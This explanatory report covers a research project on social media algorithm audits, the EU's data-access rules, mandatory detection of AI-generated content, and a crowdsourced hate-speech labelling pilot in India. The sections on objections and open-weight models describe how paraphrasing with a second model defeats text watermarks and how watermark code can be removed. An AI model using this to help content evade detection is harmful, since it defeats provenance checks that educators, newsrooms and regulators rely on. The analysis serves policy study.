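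The GPAI study was one of three proposed studies. Another would use simulated users to find out what behaviour prompts an algorithm to recommend extremist content, and the third would examine how removing or flagging posts affects later recommendations. The study with simulated users raised the fewest privacy concerns. Members of the working group asked whether users would have to give additional consent for the GPAI study, and worried about how much personal data the outside researchers would see. They recommended separate meetings with companies' engineers and lawyers, but by November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of no such meetings.

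Twitter came closest to an agreement. After the New Zealand government put the two sides in touch, the company informally offered to run the study with the method Huszár and colleagues had used. It wanted to combine this with a trial of privacy software from OpenMined, an open-source group, that lets researchers query a dataset without receiving a copy. Those talks lapsed, but in September 2022 New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a broader partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined to develop such tools.

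Knott's group welcomed the partnership but did not want to wait for the software, since Huszár and colleagues had managed without it. Elon Musk bought Twitter just as the group's 2022 report was going to press. In early November Musk laid off about half the staff, including most of the ethics team that had been talking to Knott's group, and the plan for a study at Twitter collapsed.

Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now called X, withdrew academic researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. Twitter's informal offer had depended entirely on who ran the company, so Knott and his colleagues now looked for a right of access that a new owner could not withdraw.

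### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offered such a right. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public health and children, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that is not public.

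In 2023 the project asked only for researchers to be able to re-analyse tests that companies had already run. In *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues went further, asking for researchers to be able to run their own A/B tests.

Companies design tests to answer commercial questions, so records of past tests may not include the version of the algorithm that a researcher wants to study, or the right measures of harm. With their own tests, researchers could also try out remedies. In return, Knott and colleagues accepted tighter controls. Users would have to give explicit consent, and reviewers would assess each proposal for its ethics and scientific value, much as public funding bodies do. Researchers would test a change first in a simulation of the platform, where one existed, then on company staff, and finally on the public.

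The Commission's detailed rules on access, known as the delegated act, took effect in October 2025. They list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers might request, which is close to what the project had asked for in 2023. The case for the 2024 request is weaker, because a right to data does not obviously include a right to run a new experiment. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and that companies tend to interpret it narrowly, as ready-made sets of aggregated figures. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for a broad interpretation.

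In a keynote talk on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers had therefore not obtained even the narrower kind of access, and no request for A/B test data had succeeded under this provision. Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision for most large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform and meet strict data security standards.

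The Commission has shown that it will enforce other parts of Article 40. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, used misleading blue check marks and kept an inadequate archive of advertisements. Because the finding on researchers' access concerned public data, it did not settle whether researchers can obtain the results of a platform's experiments, let alone run new ones.

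### The Social Data Science Alliance

In 2025 Knott, Pedreschi and others founded the Social Data Science Alliance to help researchers decide what to study once they have access. Other groups already advised on applications or tracked their progress. In a seminar abstract, *What scientific research programme does DSA Article 40 enable?*, Knott, Grabowicz and colleagues say the Alliance aims to define a whole field of research, and they give its membership as 79 individuals and five supporting organisations.

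For its first project, the Alliance asked members which questions they most wanted to answer with non-public data, and they suggested well over a hundred. A first summary, *What are the important research questions to ask about VLOPs* ("VLOPs" are very large online platforms), came out in December 2025. Regulators can use the survey to gauge demand for such data, but it covers only people who had chosen to join an alliance for this kind of research.

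Knott and colleagues sorted the questions by what a platform's staff do. Engineers build and adjust algorithms, other staff monitor the effects, and executives set policies for how to respond. Each activity can concern either recommender algorithms or content moderation systems. The researchers can also specify a type of user, content and event, so that one general question covers many particular ones. For example, they might ask how much dangerous speech young adults see during an election, then ask the same about immigrants during a pandemic.

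Many members also wanted to know how platforms define such categories. A researcher who doesn't know what a company counts as "dangerous speech" will struggle to request the right data. Companies have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, and Knott and colleagues asked whether these should include the definitions. According to Bruns, Weller called the existing catalogues highly superficial.

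### An experiment without the platform's help

In the 2024 brief, Knott and colleagues called A/B tests "the only way" to test effectively whether recommender algorithms cause changes in users. An experiment on X has since shown that outsiders can do this without access to a company's testing system. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so in the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

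About a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The researchers found no significant change in which party people supported or in how hostile they felt towards the other side.

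Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led some users to follow the accounts of conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after they left the algorithmic feed. This resembles the feedback loop that worried Knott's group, since a choice the algorithm encouraged shaped what users saw later. But the study did not show people moving towards ever more extreme content.

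The result refutes the strong version of the group's claim. Researchers still need access, because Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered. In another recent study, researchers partly got around this limit by using a browser extension to rearrange posts in users' X feeds, and found an effect on hostility between parties. But outside researchers still cannot test changes to the algorithm itself across a whole platform.

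Outside experiments also have far fewer participants. About 1,200 people in the X experiment had started on the chronological feed. With groups of 600, the standard error in the invented example above would be about 0.84 points, nearly three times the gap. Outside experiments can therefore detect fairly large shifts in opinion, but studying a rare outcome such as contact with terrorist material would probably require as many participants as a platform can include.

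### Consent, privacy and the limits of platform data

Consent is the hardest ethical problem, because asking for it weakens the method. In 2022 Knott and colleagues wrote that one advantage of A/B tests was that companies could include any user, since everyone had accepted the terms of service. Twitter's lawyers had approved the study by Huszár and colleagues on similar grounds, reasoning that the company had created the two groups to improve its product. Few users realise they have agreed to such experiments. The explicit consent that the group proposed in 2024 is fairer to them, but people who volunteer may differ from those who refuse, a criticism the group had itself made of outside studies.

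Experiments on users may also expose people to harm in order to measure it. Knott and colleagues pointed to medical trials, in which researchers test products with possible side effects under close supervision. The comparison works best when researchers test a feed they expect to be safer than the current one, since nobody should end up worse off than before. Giving people a feed that researchers expect to be more harmful than their current one is harder to justify.

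Privacy seems easier to manage. The published results would be averages over large groups, and nobody would need to see the algorithm's code. The main concern in the Forum's discussions was what the outside researchers might see while working inside a company. Confidentiality agreements and software like OpenMined's could reduce that risk, although someone independent would still need enough access to check the results.

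Even a perfect A/B test would miss some of the most important harms if it relied only on a platform's records of what people view, click on and share. Those records don't show what people think, since a person may watch an extremist video out of horror or curiosity. Gauthier and colleagues found the changes of opinion in the X experiment by asking participants about their views. Researchers with access to a platform could also survey users who agreed to take part and combine their answers with the platform's records.

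Surveys would not help measure harms that affect everyone at once. Politicians and news outlets may write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, and these posts also reach people who use a chronological feed. An A/B test compares two groups on the same platform, so it cannot measure a change that has already reached both.

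## What rules did the project propose for AI-generated and harmful content?

Knott's GPAI project proposed that developers should not release a generative AI model to the public until they demonstrate a reliable way to detect its output. EU law now requires part of this. The project also proposed that all social media platforms in a country should train their harmful content classifiers on one shared set of posts, which members of the public would label. It tested this idea in a small pilot in India.

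### A detector before release

In July 2023, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues set out the first version of the rule in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The rule would require a developer to demonstrate a detection mechanism, a tool that tells whether its model made all or part of an item, and to offer the tool to the public free of charge when it releases the model.

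OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months and studied how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. Software was right about 95 per cent of the time on texts of around 200 words, but as little as 74 per cent when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI did not repeat this process for its later models.

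The July report covered only state-of-the-art models. In October, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to all general-purpose generative models intended for public use. Knott and his colleagues had claimed in July that people have a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced what they read. In October they relied more on particular needs, such as a teacher's need to know how much a student has learned, or a patient's need to know how carefully a doctor has checked written advice. They compared this to food labelling, where the law requires some information because buyers need it, without giving them a right to know everything. The argument from need is easier to defend because legislators can weigh the need against the cost.

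Knott and his colleagues placed the duty on developers because nobody else can meet it reliably. People who want to deceive will not obey a law that requires them to label the AI-generated content they share. Outside detectors look for differences between human and machine writing, and these differences shrink as models improve. A developer can instead build a signal into the output or keep a record of it. The rule would also be practical to enforce, since most AI products run on a few underlying models.

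### Metadata, watermarks and logs

Developers can attach provenance metadata, a signed note in a file that records where the file came from. Camera makers and photo-editing companies already use C2PA, an open standard for this metadata, so it can help authenticate real photographs as well as identify artificial ones. But people can lose or remove the note when they copy a file, and plain text copied from a chatbot has no file to hold it.

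A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally be "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally makes such choices with a random number, but with a watermark it uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

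Watermark detection works better on long texts. Suppose the key favours half of the possible words at each point, and a watermark raises the share of favoured words in a text from 50 to 60 per cent. For a text of *n* words, the standard error of that share is 50/√*n* percentage points. With 25 words the standard error is 10 points, as large as the effect, so detection is unreliable. With 400 words it is 2.5 points, and the watermark is easy to detect. Watermarks are also weaker in factual passages and computer code, where often only one word or symbol is correct.

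The third method is a private log, in which the developer keeps a copy of everything its model produces. A detector searches the log for matches, as plagiarism software does. Knott and his colleagues thought this method deserved more attention, because early research suggested that it withstands paraphrasing better than watermarks do. However, storing these copies creates a privacy risk for users, and a log cannot cover a model that people run on their own computers.

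### Objections to the rule

The most serious objection is that detectors may not be reliable enough. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark. The detector recognised four of five original texts, but none of the ten paraphrases and summaries made by another AI model. In a larger test, with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts, it caught 82 per cent of watermarked texts, but only 6.8 per cent after a second model had paraphrased them without adding its own watermark. Watermarks in images and video survived routine changes much better.

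Knott and his colleagues expected people to evade detectors, so they proposed that the law require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context". Developers would then have to improve their methods as evasion improved. The proposal left the acceptable error rates to later technical standards. Nemecek and colleagues see the lack of such standards as the main weakness of current rules, because a company can adopt a weak watermark and still claim to comply. For sensitive settings such as elections and education, they suggest that a detector should catch at least 90 per cent of AI-generated items after routine edits, while wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of other items. SynthID-Text falls far short of this. Even with a 1 per cent error rate, a detector would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand essays that students wrote themselves.

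Open-weight models pose a different problem, because anyone can download them and remove the code that adds a watermark. Knott and his colleagues replied that most such models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require later developers to keep the detection method. They also expected regulators to notice any model that became popular. They accepted that state-backed groups and others acting in bad faith would ignore the rule, and left those cases to ordinary policing.

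They suggested three ways to meet the cost: companies could earn advertising revenue from free detectors, small developers could build on open-source tools, and governments could fund research. Companies may worry more about losing customers. According to a 2024 news report, OpenAI had a detector that was 99.9 per cent effective on long enough texts, but had not released it. Nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users surveyed had said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival did not. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, since none would then lose users by complying.

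Text that people and AI write together is harder to deal with. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) argued that a detector should not label a person's text as AI-generated just because a chatbot tidied it up. They saw this as another reason to rely on developers, who can check the user's request and omit the watermark when the person did most of the writing.

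Anthropic's watermark solves only part of this problem. It affects only the words that Anthropic's model, Claude, chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little of a pattern to detect. But a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, and the detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI-generated.

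### Who should have to use detectors?

In the 2024 paper, Knott and his colleagues also considered who should use reliable detectors once they exist. They expected schools and many businesses to adopt them voluntarily, to protect their reputations. They thought newspapers and broadcasters had a moral duty to check what they publish and label AI-generated material, and they asked governments to consider making this a legal duty.

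The group wanted stricter rules for social media companies, which have less reason to present themselves as trustworthy sources. The law would require these companies to check every post. The companies could usually leave AI-generated posts up with a label, but if users published large amounts of such content for advertising revenue, the companies would show their posts to fewer people. They would remove groups of accounts that one person or organisation runs to spread AI-generated content for a single purpose. Users could choose not to see any AI-generated content. Search companies would leave out of their results websites that publish a lot of AI-generated material without saying so, but the group wanted regulators to see first whether competition led search companies to do this without a law.

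Knott and his colleagues argued that these measures may threaten free speech less than other kinds of moderation. They reasoned that someone who posts a text that an AI system wrote from scratch has shared the text but not expressed it. This is not convincing as a general rule, because people often express their views by sharing words that someone else wrote. The argument is stronger for anonymous accounts that post automatically, for which the group wanted the strictest measures.

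Labels can also mislead. Nemecek and colleagues cite evidence that when only some misleading items carry a warning, readers become more likely to believe the ones without it. Knott's group proposed that media companies tell users whenever their detectors are not working reliably. Text watermarks survive paraphrasing poorly, so companies might have to display that message most of the time.

The group's most controversial recommendation was that governments prevent developers from openly releasing new "frontier" models (the most capable ones). Open models let people remove detection code and practise evading other companies' detectors. But a ban might not achieve much, because people could still use smaller open models that write convincingly. The group pointed out in its own 2023 paper that developers can train small models to imitate large ones, and that a model's realism therefore matters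 more than its complexity. A ban would also make independent testing harder. Nemecek and colleagues could test SynthID-Text only because both the watermark and the model they used were open.

### Did the proposal influence the law?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

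The project regards Article 50(2) as the substance of its proposal, and they share the central idea that developers are responsible for making their output detectable. But Article 50(2) does not require developers to demonstrate a detector before release or to give the public a free one, both of which the project had presented as essential.

In 2024 Knott and colleagues wrote that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had helped to shape the new rules in the EU and the United States. The dates make part of this claim doubtful. In their October 2023 paper they said that the European Parliament's amendments to the draft Act made "some reference to our proposal". The Parliament adopted those amendments on 14 June 2023, before the group published its first report in July, though members may have shared their ideas earlier. China had already required providers to mark AI-generated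 content in 2022, so the general idea was not new.

The final text of the Act is better evidence of the project's influence. Its introductory recitals list logging among the possible methods, and Knott's group had promoted logging when most discussion was about watermarks. That is consistent with influence but does not prove it. Nemecek and colleagues, who are independent of the project, cite the October paper as an earlier proposal to make detection a condition of release, but do not credit it with shaping the Act.

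The American evidence is weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked officials for reports and guidance on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. It followed a Senate hearing at which Bengio and Russell testified, but it did not legally require companies to make their output detectable. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

### What companies do in 2026

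Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for models launched before then. A code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty applies either way. According to Anthropic, which signed in July, the code has about 190 signatories. They commit to marking AI-generated content, but the code does not prescribe a particular technique, because no single technique yet has all four qualities that Article 50(2) requires. Until there are common tests, companies assess their own methods.

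Anthropic uses a version of the SynthID-Text watermark for writing and C2PA metadata for images and other files. It has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, so it is adding it to new models worldwide. It also plans to extend the watermark to older models. Knott's group had predicted in 2024 that companies would apply EU rules elsewhere for this kind of reason. OpenAI, by contrast, has made its text watermark optional outside the EU.

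The public still has less access to detectors than the project wanted. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service. OpenAI requires people to apply for access to its detector. Google has published its detection software, but anyone who wants to check text from Google's own products must apply for the settings. Each company's detector also recognises only that company's watermark. Knott's group had foreseen this problem and proposed a single tool that would query the detectors for all widely used models.

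### A shared training set for harmful content

The project's other proposal concerned the posts that social media companies use to train their harmful content classifiers. Each company collects and labels its own set in private, so outsiders cannot see the labels, which probably differ from one company to another. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (2024), Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, including Knott, argued that these labels, rather than a platform's written policy, define what counts as harmful content there.

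The project proposed that all platforms in a country or region train their classifiers on a single shared set of posts. A representative sample of the public would label the posts, in effect holding an opinion poll on each one. Companies would have more examples to train on, and regulators could compare the companies' classifiers by testing them all on posts held back from training.

The labels describe what a platform should do with a post: remove it, downrank it so fewer people see it, leave it alone, or uprank it so more people see it. Choosing an action makes people weigh free speech against harm for each post.

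People often disagree about how to label a post, and the project wanted classifiers to learn how much. Most training sets record only the most popular label, but these classifiers would learn the share of people who chose each one. A platform could then be more lenient with posts that divide opinion. A standard measure of this disagreement is entropy, which in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the labels, where *p* is the share of people who chose each label.

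| Labels from ten people | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 remove, 3 downrank, 2 leave | 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 | about 1.49 bits |
| 9 remove, 1 downrank, 0 leave | 0.14 + 0.33 + 0 | about 0.47 bits |

"Remove" is the most popular label in both cases, so both posts would get the same label in an ordinary training set. However, entropy ignores how far apart the labels are, so an even split between "remove" and "leave" counts the same as an even split between "remove" and "downrank".

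### The pilot in India

The project tested the method on tweets about Indian elections, because political hate speech in India frequently leads to violence. In 2023, ten people labelled 1,007 tweets. In 2024, a group of 17 labelled another 333, each receiving at least 11 labels. Most of the 17 set aside 15 tweets as impossible to classify. The labels were unanimous for only 39 of the remaining 318.

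The researchers then used the labels to train three language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, as classifiers. They trained each model first on HASOC, an existing collection of social media posts in English, Hindi and other languages, and then on the project's own labels. The two sets of labels do not match well. HASOC sorts posts by what they contain, such as hatred of a group or abuse of an individual, and gives each post a single right answer. The researchers expected the mismatch to cause problems but had to use the data that existed. Predicting disagreement was the more original part of the plan, and accuracy alone would not show whether a classifier could do it.

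In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of tweets and chose the more hateful one in each pair. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these choices into a score for each tweet. In this model, the chance that people choose tweet A over tweet B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, people should choose A three times out of four. A platform could use the scores to decide how far to downrank a post. The project also began a study of memes, with 20 participants.

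Chakraborti and colleagues presented this work as a trial of their methods, and the participants were far from representative of India. Of the 17 people in the second phase, 12 were men and 10 came from West Bengal. All had a degree or were studying for one. Fourteen were Hindu, two were Muslim and one was Christian.

### Can a majority judge hatred of a minority?

A larger and more representative sample would fix most of these faults, but Muslims and Christians, who are frequent targets of hate speech, would still be a small share of it. Tech Policy Press' *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* reports that one monitoring group verified 1,319 hate speech events against Muslims and Christians in India in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2023.

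Recording disagreement does not solve this problem. Suppose all three of the pilot's non-Hindu participants wanted a tweet removed and all 14 Hindus wanted it left alone. The entropy would be about 0.67 bits, less than half the figure for the 5–3–2 split above, so the tweet would look fairly uncontroversial. If a few Hindus also wanted it removed, the entropy would rise, and the project's suggestion to treat divisive posts leniently would be another reason to leave the tweet up.

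The project's best answer is that the law comes first. Where a country bans hate speech against religious groups, platforms must remove it whatever the public thinks, and the public's labels would guide only the decisions the law leaves open. The project also suggested that people could judge, like jurors, whether a post meets a legal definition. But the law does not yet cover downranking, so majority opinion would still decide how widely platforms spread hostile posts that are legal.

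Platforms could give more weight to the views of the people a post targets, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify. The Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022) describes an Indian fact-checker who faced this question in Kerala, where supporters of the communist party often attack a right-wing group online. The group is a minority there, and the fact-checker wondered whether that made the attacks hate speech. The pilot recorded each participant's religion, caste category and home state, so a larger study could at least report how each group labelled a post before combining the results.
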